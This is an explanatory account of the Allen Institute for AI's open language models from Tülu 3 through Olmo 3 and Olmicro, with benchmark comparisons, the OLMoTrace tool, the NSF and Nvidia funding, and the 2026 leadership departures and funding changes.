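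Tülu 3 performed well compared with other models of late 2024. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 76.2, ahead of Meta's own version of the same model (74.1) and two small closed models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (69.6). The 405-billion-parameter version reached 80.7, just below OpenAI's GPT-4o (81.6). According to the abstract, Tülu 3 also beat Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which is true at 70 billion parameters but not at the smallest size, where Qwen led by 66.5 to 65.1.

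### Whether DeepSeek followed Ai2

In January 2025, two months after Tülu 3, DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, which had also learned from automatically checked answers. Despite the timing, the two papers give little evidence that DeepSeek followed Ai2's lead. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits a member of the DeepSeek team, Junxiao Song, with introducing rule-based rewards for maths and with proposing the training algorithm, which DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't date the rule-based rewards, so Ai2 may have had some influence, though two months would have left little time for it. Ai2 wasn't the first to use the method either. Lambert and colleagues describe it as a simplified form of existing approaches and cite earlier work that had used it for maths alone. They added checkable instructions, made the method one stage in training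 a general assistant, and gave it the name now commonly used.

DeepSeek's algorithm is also different because it has the model answer each question many times and compares the answers with each other, without separately estimating the expected reward. If four attempts at the ferry question earn 10, 10, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 5, so the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1.

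The bigger difference was how far DeepSeek took the idea. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, it skipped the imitation stage and trained for more than 10,000 steps. The model's written reasoning grew longer, it began to check its own work, and its score on a contest for strong high-school mathematicians rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Ai2 had a similar method but used it only to refine its models at the end of training. "We were too slow to react to reasoning models," Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* (2026), after leaving the institute.

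### OLMo 2 and OLMoTrace

Ai2 had meanwhile continued its own line of models with OLMo 2, which came in 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions and was trained on up to 5 trillion tokens, twice as many as the first OLMo. On its *Language models* page, Ai2 called it the best fully open model to date and a competitor to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A 32-billion-parameter version followed.

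In April 2025 Ai2 gave the public a way to use the training data without programming. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which Farhadi co-wrote, presents a tool that marks the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, explains the steps with an answer about Celine Dion. The tool splits the answer into tokens. From the start of each word, it looks for the longest run of text that also occurs in the training data, using an index that can search trillions of tokens quickly. It then adjusts the matches so that they don't split words, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In the example it finds "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and several similar fragments.

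OLMoTrace is good at finding copied text but much worse at finding the origin of an idea. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned the fact there. A common phrase may occur on thousands of pages, and the model may have learned the fact from a page that words it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of this weakness on computer code. When the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on passages longer than 15, because every new name broke the match.

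### Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which Farhadi again co-authored, reports that Ai2 trained it on nearly 6 trillion tokens of a new collection, Dolma 3, and published the data and checkpoints for every stage, including post-training. The main model, Olmo 3 Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an updated OLMoTrace can link those reasoning steps to the training data, GeekWire reported. Three weeks later Ai2 released Olmo 3.1, which it made by continuing the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement.

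These are some of the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report. K2-V2 is another fully open model, and Qwen 3 is open-weight.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 0.9 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 36.4 | 57.7 | 37.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 10.6 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
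| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 80.1 | 13.3 | 79.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 36.4 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 88.4 | 88.8 |

Olmo 3 performed far better than OLMo 2, mostly because the older model had not learned to reason at length. It beat Qwen 3 in contest maths but trailed it in programming, logic and science, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Its largest lead was on IFBench, which Ai2 designed, so that result deserves some caution. The comparison included no closed models and none above 70 billion parameters. Olmo 3 was very good for its size but did not rival the best systems of 2025.

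Olmo 3 also relied on other models more than "fully open" might suggest. Lambert explained in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the Think and Instruct versions were trained partly on the outputs of leading open and closed models. Anyone can read those outputs in the published data, but the companies behind the closed models have not disclosed how their models produced them.

### Use by other researchers

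Ai2 released 111 models in 2024, though the number of distinct models was smaller because developers often publish one model at several stages. The first two sizes of Tülu 3 would account for seven of the 111 on their own. In August 2026 Ai2 said in its newsletter that it published more new artifacts each year than any other organisation tracked by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage there to nearly two petabytes. These figures measure how much Ai2 uploaded, and the newsletter gave no download counts to show how much other people used.

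Individual studies are better evidence. In September 2026 engineers at Google, with help from Ai2, retrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from scratch on Google's own chips and software. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that their version matched the original on text neither model had trained on. The engineers chose Olmo because it was a strong modern model with everything published, a combination they called rare. They couldn't have done this with Qwen or Llama, whose training data is secret.

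Ettinger and colleagues describe a case where undisclosed training data had misled researchers. Many studies of reinforcement learning used open-weight models, and in some of them meaningless rewards improved scores about as much as correct ones did. One explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions, so almost any further training led them to produce the answers. Researchers can't settle this without seeing the training data. Ai2 therefore released RL-Zero, a set of models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and removed overlaps between the data used in the two stages.

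By November 2026 Ai2 had also listed outside studies of unintended model behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the origins of reasoning ability. In one example on the list, a group at Stony Brook University used Ai2's search engine for public text to trace the phrases in books that detectors had flagged as AI-written. This work needed open data but no Olmo model. Danish researchers adapted FlexOlmo, an Ai2 design for models built from separately trained parts, for a national project on Danish language models.

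Practical users needed the data less, but it mattered to some of them. Nextcloud, a collaboration platform whose users include Germany's federal government, chose Olmo 3 as a model that organisations could run on their own machines and gave it its highest ethical rating, according to Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (2026).

### Lambert's assessment

In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert wrote that Ai2's work had been influential "despite obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of similar size. He judged that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and "falling further behind". Companies were moving quickly into new methods, such as training models to carry out long tasks with tools, and nobody was publishing complete recipes at the same pace.

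In the same essay he argued that the best of Ai2's work was "research infrastructure". Ai2 could never answer all the interesting questions about training by itself, so it published recipes that let other people ask them. Many graduate students at a leading university had recently told him they were building on Olmo.

The two judgements are partly compatible. A student can learn how models memorise text by studying one that is two years out of date. But some questions only arise in models with recent abilities. If open recipes don't include training on long tasks, outsiders can't study how that training goes wrong, and much of the current worry about AI is about those failures.

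Results from Marin, another open project, which is funded by a nonprofit, support Lambert's pessimism about post-training. Marin released a model called Snowball in October 2026. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and attributes the gap to immature open software for reinforcement learning and a shortage of good public data. Other new laboratories, Feuer wrote, bought private datasets from brokers and hired large teams to build what they needed. Pre-training looks more hopeful. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that on 5 November Marin finished pre-training a model with 535 billion parameters, more than sixteen times as many as the largest Olmo, on 18 trillion tokens.

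### Olmo in late 2026

By early December 2026, a year after releasing Olmo 3.1, Ai2 had not released a successor. Ai2 (2026) reported that the next Olmo was in pre-training in October, with two changes meant to save computing power. It is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. It also replaces some of the layers that look back over the whole preceding text with layers that keep a running summary of it. Olmo Hybrid, an experimental model with only the second change, matched the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on MMLU after training on 49 percent fewer tokens. Wiggers (2026) wrote in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* that the training software, which Ai2 published on 1 October, can handle models approaching a trillion parameters. Ai2 has not said how large the next Olmo will be.

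The models Ai2 released in the last few months were mostly small. AstaBrief, which writes reports with citations for scientists, has 8 billion parameters, and Ai2 described it only as "open-weights". In the first week of December, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters, and Molmo 3, the latest in its family of models that handle images as well as text. *Molmo 3* has versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, comes with training data and code, and adds an understanding of three-dimensional space. Earlier in the year, Ai2 had extended the Molmo family to web browsing and robots.

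The release closest to the original purpose of OLMo was Olmicro, on 30 November. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints. The models share a single recipe so that researchers can see how abilities change with size. The largest averaged 56.5 on Ai2's tests, about the same as SmolLM3, a slightly larger open model trained on more than twice as many tokens. Pre-training the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, which many university laboratories could manage.

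## Funding, Farhadi's departure and Ai2 since March 2026

A university laboratory may be able to afford the smallest Olmicro, but the main Olmo models cost far more. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that in some cases 82 percent of a training effort goes into exploratory work. At that rate, Ai2 spends about four and a half hours of processor time on experiments for every hour on the model it releases. It gives the model away, so it can't recover the money from customers. It also has to keep researchers whom companies would like to hire.

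For years Paul Allen's money paid for almost all of Ai2's work, first through his company Vulcan and then through his estate. By early 2026 Ai2 had won a large award from outside the Allen organisations, and a new foundation had replaced the estate as its main funder.

### The National Science Foundation and Nvidia project

The award came in August 2025 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds much of the country's university research, and the chipmaker Nvidia. It supports a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). NSF promised $75 million over five years and Nvidia $77 million, for a total of $152 million. Part of Nvidia's share was probably equipment rather than cash, since GeekWire described the total as "funding and infrastructure" and reported that Nvidia would supply its own computers and software.

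NSF funded the project because powerful models had become too expensive for university laboratories to build and study, which limited the questions academics could ask. Ai2 was to build fully open models, trained on scientific papers and data, to help researchers analyse the literature, write code and connect new results to old ones. Researchers were to use them first to discover new materials, predict what proteins do and study the weaknesses of language models themselves. Noah Smith leads the project, which also supports teams at the University of Washington and at universities in Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico. GeekWire reported that Ai2 planned to spend most of the money on computing power and expected the first major model about 18 months into the project, which would be early 2027.

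The project gave Farhadi something close to the public investment in computing he had asked the Senate for in 2023. He called fully open AI "a necessity" for the United States to keep its scientific lead. The Trump administration backed the project as part of its AI Action Plan but cared less than Farhadi did about the difference between kinds of openness. In the NSF announcement, the White House science policy director Michael Kratsios praised "open-source and open-weight models" together.

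Spread evenly over the five years, $152 million is about $30 million a year, less than a third of Ai2's budget in 2022. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that companies at the frontier spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Even $1 billion a year would be about 33 times Ai2's $30 million.

The new computers came online in May 2026 in a data centre outside Austin, Texas, according to GeekWire. They use Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, and a company called Cirrascale manages them. Ai2 did not say how many chips it had, but said that the cluster "prioritizes how effectively its capacity is used and shared". It also argued that an hour of computing achieves more when spent on an open model than in a company, because other laboratories don't have to repeat the experiments. Farhadi had made this point in 2023.

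This is a good argument for NSF, which wants science as a whole to benefit, but it gives less reason to think Ai2 can keep up. Ai2 still has to pay for its own four and a half hours of experiments, while the savings go mostly to other laboratories, including companies, which can read Ai2's results for free and add private results of their own.

### The departures of March 2026

Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had discussed Farhadi's exit for around six months. The talks therefore began in about September 2025, roughly a month after the NSF award and two months before Olmo 3 came out.

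Ai2 told its staff on Thursday, 12 March 2026, that Farhadi was leaving, and his last day was the next day. He also gave up his seat on the board. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, who had worked with him at Xnor.ai and Apple, was leaving as well. GeekWire put the staff at roughly 200, compared with nearly 300 in late 2024. Ai2 appears to have shrunk before its leaders left, though GeekWire did not explain the difference.

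Farhadi gave no reason for leaving in his statement that day. He said that Ai2 was entering its next phase "from a position of real strength", and he cited more than 300 models and other releases with over 33 million downloads. Hilf explained that Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI.

On 24 March GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Lebrecht, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna for the organisation led by Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. A week earlier Suleyman had narrowed his job to running Microsoft's Superintelligence team. The team, formed in November 2025, was helping to reduce the company's dependence on OpenAI's models. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna were to keep their professorships at the University of Washington.

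Farhadi wrote on LinkedIn that the job was a chance to work on something that "goes beyond what a frontier lab can do alone", with AI "built from within a frontier ecosystem". By "ecosystem" he presumably meant Microsoft's products, customers and data centres. This was the closest he came to giving a public reason for the move. The lines GeekWire quoted are about scale and reach and don't mention openness. He was joining a team named after superintelligence, sixteen months after dismissing AGI as marketing jargon.

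Losing the two researchers may have hurt Ai2 more than losing its chief executive. Hajishirzi co-led both OLMo and OMAI, and Krishna had led the work on Molmo. Both had represented Ai2 at Nvidia's annual conference the week before, where Hajishirzi joined Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on a panel about the future of open models. Peter Clark, again interim chief executive, said that a "broad, experienced team" would carry on the work with NSF and Nvidia.

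### Cost and the change of funder

Hilf blamed the cost, telling GeekWire on the day of the announcement that "it's really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." He said the board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money.

The funding figures partly support Hilf's explanation. Ai2's main funder is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create and that launched publicly in August 2025. If it gave away 5 percent a year, roughly the minimum that US law sets for private foundations, it would distribute about $155 million, and it also supports bioscience and the environment. Even with all of that money, Ai2 could not match companies that spend billions. But a nonprofit can afford more than Ai2 had tried. Marin, which also runs on nonprofit money, later pre-trained a far larger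 model than any Olmo. Hilf's explanation therefore accounts well for a researcher who wants to work at the frontier, but less well for people leaving a family of mid-sized models that Ai2 had managed to pay for.

GeekWire reported a second explanation from unnamed people it described as having knowledge of the situation. They said the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its overall annual grant to Ai2 with a proposal-based process, and that future support would probably favour practical applications over open foundation models. GeekWire thought this helped explain why researchers who build models were leaving.

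The form of a grant matters a lot for this kind of work. Ai2 had hoped to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025 but released it in November, partly because, as Lambert recalled in Interconnects, it got "the slim chance to train a bigger model". Managers can take such a chance mid-year if they have an annual grant for the whole institute, but a proposal requires them to say in advance what they will build and what it is for. That is easier for a tool that tracks illegal fishing than for a general model, where most of the effort may go into experiments with unpredictable results.

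The fund's spokesperson answered that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies. This doesn't contradict the unnamed sources, who described how the fund would pay and what it would prefer. The spokesperson's account of the strategies may well have been accurate, since the fund was still hiring senior staff months later. In September, it named Jane Dietze of Brown University as its first chief investment officer (Bishop, 2026, *Tech Moves*).

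Another of the fund's grants fits what the sources described. According to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*, the fund supports researchers at the Allen Institute, the University of Washington and Fred Hutch who are building AI models for biological design. The models, data and tools are to be open. So the fund seems willing to pay for open models when they have a definite use.

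The two explanations are probably both true, and they overlap. Hilf's question about the best use of philanthropic money closely resembles the one the fund was reportedly asking. The board and the Allen organisations also overlap, since Jody Allen, the trustee of her brother's trust, is a director and Hilf used to run Vulcan. The high cost of frontier work explains why Farhadi would look to a company. The change in funding adds a reason for Hajishirzi and Krishna to leave at the same time, because it put even the next mid-sized Olmo in doubt. But the evidence for that change comes from anonymous sources. Hilf and GeekWire's sources agreed that Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes, so any effect on the models would show from 2027.

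Lambert, who worked on post-training and left later in 2026, wrote in Interconnects that once Olmo 3 was out, "it was clear that some changes were coming", and that he never got another big post-training project started. He did not say what the changes were or who wanted them, so his account doesn't establish the cause, but it shows that the uncertainty affected the work months before the public announcement. He also wrote that colleagues did great work in the spring of 2026, and that Ai2's culture would survive "the rebuild", with plenty of resources for research. In his farewell note to the staff, he urged Ai2 to stay as ambitious as possible and not to shy away from the biggest issues in the field, which suggests he was not sure it would.

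### Ai2 under Clark

Hilf wanted a new chief executive with scientific depth, experience of running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and he admitted that few people have all three. Ai2 had not named a new chief executive by early December 2026. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, an organisation profile that cites figures from August 2026, describes Clark as the interim chief. The search has now taken about as long as the board took to replace Etzioni after his last day.

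In May Clark published his priorities, which GeekWire summarised as open models, longer-term research and applied work in areas such as scientific discovery and environmental science. Iz Beltagy, a co-author of the first OLMo paper, returned that spring as the Olmo team's new research lead. In *Open by design* Beltagy compared the moment to the start of the project, with "disparate threads of research waiting to be woven together", and said the plans included new architectures, larger pre-training runs and reinforcement learning. The team was also asking scientists what they needed from the next models.

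In July, Ai2 restated its case for full openness in the essay *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026). Its best example is a study by Arb Research and several universities, which used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models seem to improve more than they have. Ai2 also wrote that smaller institutions needed viable ways to build advanced systems.

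The support Ai2 has announced since March mostly helps it distribute its models or apply AI to particular problems. Under the August agreement that enlarged its storage, Hugging Face also lifted its usual limits on download traffic for Ai2, which helps because the institute publishes hundreds of checkpoints for a single model. In November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for climate research (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 will turn NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead. To do this, it has to add the ocean and make the model reliable in a climate warmer than the one in its training data. It will also release the training code. The grant is worth more than a fifth of what the NSF project provides in an average year, and it pays for one well-defined application.

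Ai2 is looking for more partners. In December it was advertising for a *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*. The job includes judging whether a partnership connects Ai2's work to real use, proves its technology outside the institute or "unlocks funding for a roadmap we already want to pursue". The last phrase suggests that Ai2 still wants to choose its own research and then find sponsors for it.

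The advertisement describes Ai2's mission as developing "breakthrough AI that solves the world's biggest problems", and says the insight this requires lies where a deep scientific understanding of AI meets "common-good domains". Ai2's *About us* page described the mission in nearly the same words while Farhadi was still chief executive, as did Ai2 (2025) when it announced the NSF award. The fund's spokesperson was therefore right that the mission had not changed, but it is broad and doesn't mention open models, so Ai2 could keep to it without ever training another Olmo.

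Ai2's current work is better evidence, and it still reflects most of Farhadi's priorities. Ai2 is working on the next Olmo and has released DR Tulu 2 with its data and code. Its work on science and the environment continues, and its robotics work has grown. Another December job advertisement, *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics*, describes plans for 2027 to build a single open framework for training robots and testing them on real hardware with scientific partners.

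Language models are less prominent at Ai2 than they were in 2024. None of the lead headlines in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* from April to November named a new Olmo model. They covered web agents, robots, a cancer institute and the climate, among other things. Headlines depend on what is ready at the time, and large models take a long time to train, so a new Olmo in 2027 could quickly change this.

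The move from models to solutions, the last priority Farhadi added, has gained the most since he left. This turn to applications continues something he began, even if the funder now has its own reasons to want it. In one new project, CellOLMo, Ai2 and the Allen Institute are combining an open language model with data on single brain cells from people with Alzheimer's disease. Ai2 advertised for a researcher, in *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, to run controlled experiments on whether a model that also learns from biological text does better than one trained on the cell data alone. Ai2 plans to release the code, data and weights.
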